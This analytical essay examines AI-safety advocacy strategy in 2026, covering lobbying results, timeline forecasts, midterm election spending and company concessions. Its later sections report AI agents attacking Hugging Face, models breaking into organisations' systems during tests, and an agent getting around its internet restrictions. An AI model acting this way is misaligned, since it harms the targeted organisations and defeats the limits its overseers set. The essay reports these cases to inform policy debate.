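| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 120–150 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

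ControlAI recruited lawmakers about twice as fast as Zero Hour, with only about three staff working on the British Parliament. But 32 of its signatories sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and about half the rest were in the House of Lords, so roughly 46 were MPs. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in less time, but it was helped by a sympathetic press and an already popular cause, while hardly any politician had heard of ControlAI's cause. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth with a far larger staff, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008.

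About 48.5% of the lawmakers who met with ControlAI and didn't already support it went on to sign. The share across all of Parliament could be lower, because ControlAI contacted lawmakers widely and those who agreed to meet were probably more interested than the rest.

A reader of Alfour's post questioned what the signatures were worth. He counted 35 of the 650 MPs among the signatories and looked up five at random. He found that one had given a speech about superintelligence, but for the others he found either nothing on AI or comments on topics such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. He also noted that the Lords debate several subjects every working day, so he wasn't impressed that two of those debates had been about superintelligence. Alfour replied that he was only rebutting the experts who had said that politicians wouldn't listen at all. The evidence supports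 that narrower claim. Another reader thought that attention and information might be enough to get a signature, but that passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money would require real conviction.

ControlAI is a complicated example of making strong demands. In its statement, the group is blunt about the danger but asks only for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which it says the government had already promised. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that the group began by building awareness and a coalition, then steered its conversations with lawmakers towards a prohibition, which is very close to the foot-in-the-door technique of following a small request with a larger one.

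The larger request came on 8 September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban AI able to neutralise or get round human authorities in ways that seriously damage national security, and restrict the inputs developers might use to build it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026). A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The attack on Hugging Face in July may have done as much to produce this support as the earlier meetings did.

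ControlAI also has little access to the people who made that decision. lgonza found records of 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters over about 15 months, compared with about one for ControlAI. Backbenchers can put pressure on a government, but a private member's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help.

ControlAI's history allows a rough comparison between blunt and palatable campaigns. Before the Direct Institutional Plan, it ran short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes. Alfour says the results of its traditional methods were unclear, and things noticeably improved once it went to legislators directly. But AI models also improved over the same period, and the group changed its methods as well as its message, so the blunter message may not explain the better results. ControlAI now meets enough legislators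 to test this properly. It could choose at random which offices hear about extinction first and which hear about a nearer risk, then compare what they do a year later. Without such a test, advocates on either side can only see how people respond to their own approach.

### Research or political will

In mid-2026 the director of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risk, argued that the field has too many researchers and too few advocates. He warned readers to discount his view because advocacy is his think tank's work. His main evidence is that companies and governments don't use the precautions they already know about. The highest score any company had received in a rating of risk management was 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all the others would have scored 59%. No country yet requires laboratories that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous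 sequences.

He cites Greenblatt's estimates to show how much political will might matter. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if only a few people in each company work on safety. He first guessed that a strong international agreement would reduce it to about 7%, and later raised that figure to about 19%. These are one person's guesses, but even with the revised figure, an agreement would remove more than half of the risk.

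A reader doubted that existing precautions were good enough to make advocacy the priority. The director answered that measures such as incident reporting would also reveal whether the precautions were working. But if companies adopt only cheap precautions, researchers can help by making more of them cheap, which is what Redwood mainly works on. Low political will is therefore a reason to do some kinds of research as well as advocacy.

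The director is less optimistic than Alfour about persuasion. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from independent people. The two may be describing different outcomes, since one meeting can get a politician's signature without making AI one of their priorities.

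He also describes advocates in the same field hiding what they thought. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials would dismiss it if it named a risk the officials disagreed with, so the final text named none. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own version. The case resembles the problem Soares describes, but the director calls the others' choice a defensible bet about a particular audience. Nobody knows how the officials would have reacted to a blunter text.

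### Moderates who help the wrong side, and allies who cost too much

In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen warns that moderates can do harm by making a reckless course look responsible. He imagines explorers in a cave where stones have begun to fall. Some want to go deeper for treasure, and others want to leave at once. The moderates suggest going on slowly with helmets, which makes the people who want to leave look like extremists. Then a big rock falls. It might have persuaded everyone to turn back, but instead the moderates finally get the others to put on helmets.

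Lermen offers a parable but no real cases, and he builds his conclusion into the parable by assuming that helmets are useless against a collapse. If the danger were small rocks, helmets would help and the moderates would be right. But the experiments on nudges and a carbon tax make it plausible that a modest measure can weaken support for a strong one. This effect would do the most damage right after an accident, when both measures compete for the same brief attention.

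Anton Leicht, writing in early 2025, was more worried about advocates damaging their own reputations. In 2023, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Two years later, Leicht argued, they thought they understood it, and an aide could find out with a single search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. An expert linked to one side of a partisan fight could no longer pass as a neutral adviser.

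He warned advocates about "poisoned wins". They might help pass a broad state law, or ally with environmentalists who oppose data centres, or with established businesses that fear competition from AI. Opponents would then blame the advocates for every unpopular clause and every failed start-up. He mentioned popular movements only briefly, but thought that the safety field's few attempts to reach the public had backfired or come from fringe groups that wouldn't stick to a common message.

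California's SB 53 is some evidence against him. Advocates backed it within months of his warning, and it became law with little resistance. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes nearly the opposite view about the public. It argues that the field has deliberately excluded ordinary people, although most Americans already want AI to take a different course. It also argues that advocates may have to give up some control over their message to benefit from this public opinion.

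Leicht agrees with Soares that politicians notice when advocates disguise their position. He thought renaming AI safety "AI security" to please Republicans was pointless unless advocates also changed what they were asking for. But he would change the policies to suit the audience, while Soares would have advocates state their position openly.

### Can radicals and moderates divide the work?

If both approaches are useful, different people could take each one. Groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI would demand a halt, while groups such as Redwood would offer companies cheap measures. CeSIA's director favours such a split, partly because international bodies invite his think tank to meetings where they wouldn't want a campaign group. Shlegeris says specialisation partly explains his choice of approach, and that he is excited about many radical projects.

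But a contrast effect only works if the audience can tell the groups apart, as participants in the radical flank experiments could. AI safety groups share donors, staff and friends, and their opponents look for these links. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) attacked the Sanders and Casar bill by pointing out that investor Jaan Tallinn supports both ControlAI and Anthropic. The article is partisan and treats an ordinary donation as a conspiracy. The tactic could still work, because a legislator who thinks one donor is behind both the strong and the modest demand has less reason to see the modest one as a compromise.

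Relying on the same donors can also weaken the split between radical and moderate groups. Alfour says that potential funders often asked why ControlAI didn't run one of the field's less "problematic" projects. A donor who also supports moderate work may worry that blunt campaigners will reflect badly on that work, and so fund only the milder radical groups.

It is even harder for the two sides to share people than to share money. One participant in a discussion of PauseAI thought it was good that the group existed, but thought it was politically risky to say "I want a pause, but I'm willing to negotiate", because opponents would quote the first half and ignore the second. Moderates therefore have a reason to keep quiet about a pause even if they would welcome one, and Soares thinks this silence does a lot of harm. Shlegeris avoids some of this problem by asking companies for things in private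 while still publishing his views on the danger, which would be harder for a lobbyist trying to pass a bill.

The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed dividing the safety community into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this counterproductive. The division leaves little room for someone who would like a halt, doubts that it will happen, and works in the meantime on safeguards that are easy to implement.

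Even if the two wings kept their money and staff separate, they would still have to decide how many people should work in each. If Greenblatt is right about how little companies will concede, a few moderates could probably win most of those concessions, and any additional people would do more good by trying to get companies to concede more.

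## How much time is left, and how fast political will is moving

In California, almost 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047, in February 2024, and SB 53 taking effect, in January 2026. In that time advocates tried and failed to get a strong law, then got a weaker one. Whether they have time to do this again depends on how fast AI is improving and how fast voters, legislators and companies are changing their minds about it.

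### How fast the models are improving

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time human experts take, before an AI model's success rate drops to a given level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50% and 80% levels. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish much sooner. In METR's original chart, from March 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, but it has grown faster since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, puts the doubling time at four to four and a half months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow more than fiftyfold in the 23 months that California needed.

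Recent time-horizon estimates are unreliable because the best models can now do most of the tasks. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Small statistical choices also affect the estimates more than they used to. When METR fixed a modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. An error of that size hardly affects a trend in which the horizon doubles every four months, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the latest estimate.

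On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended. The update's title describes the abilities needed for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but they were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. One likely reason is that companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check the answer but hard when nobody will know for months whether an idea was good.

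Companies' own figures show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So on OpenAI's real work the 50% horizon was still only a few hours, long after METR had measured another company's model at 16 or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading, and that the gap between them and real work is widening. He is right that the horizon on real work is shorter than METR's chart suggests. But the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which should still worry anyone who wants to pass a law first.

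Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and their best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. The evidence for that guess is mostly secret, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

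Under one if-then commitment, Anthropic plans to have specific security and monitoring measures in place by the time AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August the company said it didn't believe it had reached that threshold. METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a range with the threshold near its middle. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even with 11 weeks of unusual access, outsiders couldn't settle whether Anthropic had reached it.

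### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most closely watched forecasts of short AI timelines. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

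After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. A company with such a system would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast moved by a year or more in three months, largely because of one heavily redacted report, so it could move back.

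Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) know their forecasting methods are weak. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they conceded that nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They have since added two other methods, which extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers and how much revenue AI companies earn.

Other forecasts are much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives this century at all, and a group of forecasters with strong track records gave 2047. This is a far more demanding milestone than an automated coder, because an AGI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Someone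 could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and this kind of AGI in 2050 if they think the last few occupations will be very hard to automate.

Whether that's plausible depends on what happens once AI can do AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three links: better models do more of the research work, which speeds up research as a whole, which produces better models. He thought METR's findings greatly strengthened the case for the first link but did less for the second, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could still slow them down later. So he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

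For advocates, Davidson's distinction matters as much as the dates. If progress levels off after companies automate their research, legislators could still correct a weak law in 2029 or 2030. If it keeps accelerating, they may not have time to change the law that was in force when the automation began.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people in that community thought a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government was more likely to be a few years away than months away. But in November, Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of such a disaster within six months.

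### Less than one round, or twelve

The table divides the time left, counting from December 2026, by the 23 months between SB 1047's introduction and SB 53's start date. The forecasts concern different events, and a law would ideally be in force before any of them happens.

| Forecast event | When | Rounds left at California's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (November 2026 forecast) | During 2027 | At most 0.6 |
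| Automated coder (April 2026 forecast) | Mid-2028 | 0.8 |
| AGI, superforecasters' median | 2047 | About 11 |
| AGI, experts' median | 2050 | About 12 |

This is a rough measure, because the 23 months include a veto and a second attempt. SB 53 alone took just under 12 months from introduction to taking effect. A legislature that starts in January 2027 and passes a bill on its first attempt could therefore have a law in effect before a mid-2028 deadline. It wouldn't have time to try again if the first bill failed, or to pass a modest law, see how it works and then strengthen it.

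In the two-round example from earlier, this means q, the chance of a second round, is close to zero. Advocates who think modest measures reduce risk should ask for whatever offers the largest immediate expected reduction, without worrying about its effect on the next request. Those who think only a strong measure is worth having should ask for the strong measure, since a step effect may not have time to help. With twelve rounds, even a small step effect could add up, and an alienation effect could do damage for decades. Two advocates can agree about how legislators and companies behave and still disagree about strategy because one expects an automated coder in 2028 and the other doesn't expect dangerous systems until the 2040s.

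The Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027 sits until January 2029, the month Trump's term ends. If the AI Futures Project is right, both milestones in its forecasts will arrive while he can still veto bills. Waiting for a president more supportive of strong safety measures is therefore reasonable only for people who think those forecasts are too early.

Nobody knows which forecast is right, so an advocate needs a plan that doesn't fail completely if its forecast is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Still, overestimating the time left is the worse mistake. An advocate who demands a halt by 2028 and turns out to be 20 years early will lose credibility but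 could win some of it back, while one who plans on 20 years and has two may not get to try again. That favours some urgency, but it doesn't show that an urgent, strong demand would be accepted.

### What voters want, and how much they care

American public opinion strongly favors caution on AI. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Wiblin cites a similar figure, 67%, and notes that only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

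These questions measure only a mood, because they involve no sacrifice and political will means being ready to make one. A better question is the one mentioned earlier, where four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slowed development. But that sacrifice is still abstract, since few people would notice in daily life that a more capable model had arrived six months late.

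It is harder to tell how voters rank AI against other issues. Shortly before the midterm elections, HR News (2026) wrote that polls showed widespread wariness of AI but that voters didn't yet place it high among the issues that decided their votes. Exit polls then found that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. These findings are compatible, because people often say an issue matters to them when it is the only one named, and a voter can call several issues a major factor. The exit polls also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their electricity bills. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash against Republicans.

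Voters have acted on their views most clearly over data centres. On election day they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In Texas, the Democrat who won the governorship wants to pause new data centre projects until the state adopts stronger rules, and anger over data centres hurt a Republican senator who lost his seat in Ohio, according to Mint's *US midterm election results*. Stopping data centres is one of the strong demands that Habryka thought safety advocates should have pursued instead of promises from companies. Yet most of the support for stopping them comes from people worried about their bills and neighbourhoods, and a developer that offered a town cheaper electricity might win many of them over without making any model safer.

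### The midterm elections and the money

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, taking Senate seats even in Republican states such as Texas and Kansas. The next day, the Associated Press estimated that they were on course for about 255 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). We can learn little about AI from the result, because voters' main frustrations were high prices, the war with Iran and corruption, as the Associated Press reported in *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Trump responded by vowing to veto Democratic legislation.

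Two networks of campaign groups had tried to make AI matter more directly in elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan cites an independent tracker that counted $79 million of spending by AI campaign groups across 68 House and Senate seats.

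The two networks spent most of their money on primaries, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. They spent $50.7 million there, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. HR News, reporting on the analysis, adds that the networks cut back sharply once public feeling about AI and data centres became clear.

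The largest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, by different counts. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about four percentage points. The result is hard to call a clear win for the industry because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and he had the support of the governor and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, plus another $10 million from a group Bloomberg backed. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores, because he could run as the candidate the AI industry feared.

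In November, the candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in a competitive race also lost. Two groups linked to it had spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". But almost all Republicans in close races lost, including several whom Public First had supported, so her defeat can't show how much AI money helps or hurts. Wins by industry-backed candidates in safe seats can't show this either, because those candidates would have won anyway.

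The money may matter more as a threat, because a legislator who fears an $8 million campaign may quietly drop a bill, and that loss would go uncounted. The threat has probably weakened. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills and was leading his race for Congress shortly after election day, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

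Safety advocates shouldn't take too much comfort in their own side's funding, either. Anthropic funds a network that supports stricter rules, and those rules would also bind its competitors. If legislators come to see AI safety as one company's campaign against another, they'll have an excuse to ignore it.

### What companies accepted after the break-ins

Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents coordinated the July attack on Hugging Face, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

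OpenAI and Anthropic have both briefly paused some of their work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI also shelved a model release planned for October.

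On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company also supported the call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Mark Zuckerberg didn't think the whole industry needed to slow down, and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Later that month Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

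Since then, the companies have made concessions on inspection and disclosure. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI has allowed evaluators in too. He reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published several years of data on how well its base models predict text, and had suggested that other companies do the same so that everyone could use the numbers to pace development. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies to report signs that AI is speeding up their research. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with the fastest growth after the Hugging Face attack.

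It's much harder to find any slowing down. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had released two new models, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Anthropic went public that same week. METR found that Anthropic had finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, in the weeks before and after Amodei's essay. Anthropic might have moved even faster without its safety concerns, but nothing in the public record suggests that its call for a slower pace slowed its own work.

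Companies now accept much more auditing and reporting than they used to, but they are hardly more willing to delay. They will pause for a few weeks after one of their own models misbehaves, and they will support a slowdown that also binds their rivals. No leading developer has agreed to hold back for long while others carry on. Anthropic's original RSP could have required it to do so, but the company abandoned that commitment in February. The new access for evaluators is still voluntary. Companies choose which evaluators to admit, and Anthropic decided which parts of METR's report the public could read.

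### Did waiting pay?

People who favoured accommodation can argue that 2026 vindicated them. They hadn't used up their credibility demanding a pause that nobody would accept in 2023. When models began attacking other organisations, they already knew company staff and legislators, and within weeks they could ask for a wider range of things. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Wiblin also thinks willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than it is now, which would make it sensible to save some effort for then.

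METR is the best example for this reading. It proposed RSPs in 2023 because it wanted something companies would sign, and three years later its staff spent 11 weeks inside one of those companies, Anthropic. A group that had spent those years denouncing Anthropic probably wouldn't have been given that access. Critics quoted by Mother Jones see the relationship as a weakness, since METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation and may hesitate to lose it. METR still published alarming findings, which led several forecasters to change their minds.

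But the incidents caused most of the shift in political will, and advocates had no control over when they happened or how bad they were. The Hugging Face attack was frightening but caused no reported deaths. It could have come two years later, or been far worse. Relying on an accident means betting that it will be serious enough to change minds but mild enough to leave time to act. For someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, that bet may already have failed, because more than four months after the attack Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety.

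Critics of accommodation see the same events as proof that it wasted years. Companies could have endorsed a collective slowdown in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all of them to stop together. Most of their leaders endorsed one only in September 2026, when their models were already doing much of the work of building the next ones. Meanwhile, many people who might have campaigned for a slowdown were helping companies write policies, and the promise to pause was removed from the most ambitious of those policies before anyone could use it.

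This reading is right that the companies came round late, but it doesn't show that a louder demand would have moved them sooner. They refused the strong demand in 2023, when the case for it rested mostly on arguments about future systems, and warmed to it after their own agents had attacked real organisations. Their views followed the evidence of danger more closely than advocates' demands. Anyone who claims that accommodation lost three years would have to show that legislators in 2023 or 2024 would have accepted a slowdown if more people had pressed for it. ControlAI's later success with British lawmakers makes that a little more believable, although it won only signatures and a bill that the government opposes.

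The timing also counts against the idea that RSPs led companies step by step towards accepting limits. If they had, the policies would probably have become stricter as companies gained experience with them. Instead, Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, and its chief executive called for a slower pace seven months later, after the break-ins. The policies may still have helped by giving companies the tests and vocabulary to recognise what had gone wrong, though that is a smaller benefit than their supporters promised.

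Some people have changed sides as their sense of the time left has changed. In 2023 Christiano helped design RSPs as a compromise that companies could accept. In November 2026, expecting very rapid progress soon, he called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign, began spending at least a million dollars on a demand to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good laws. He therefore treats the strong demand as a way to gain time for more modest measures. This makes sense if the short forecasts are right, but Congress would have to act quickly on the pause itself.
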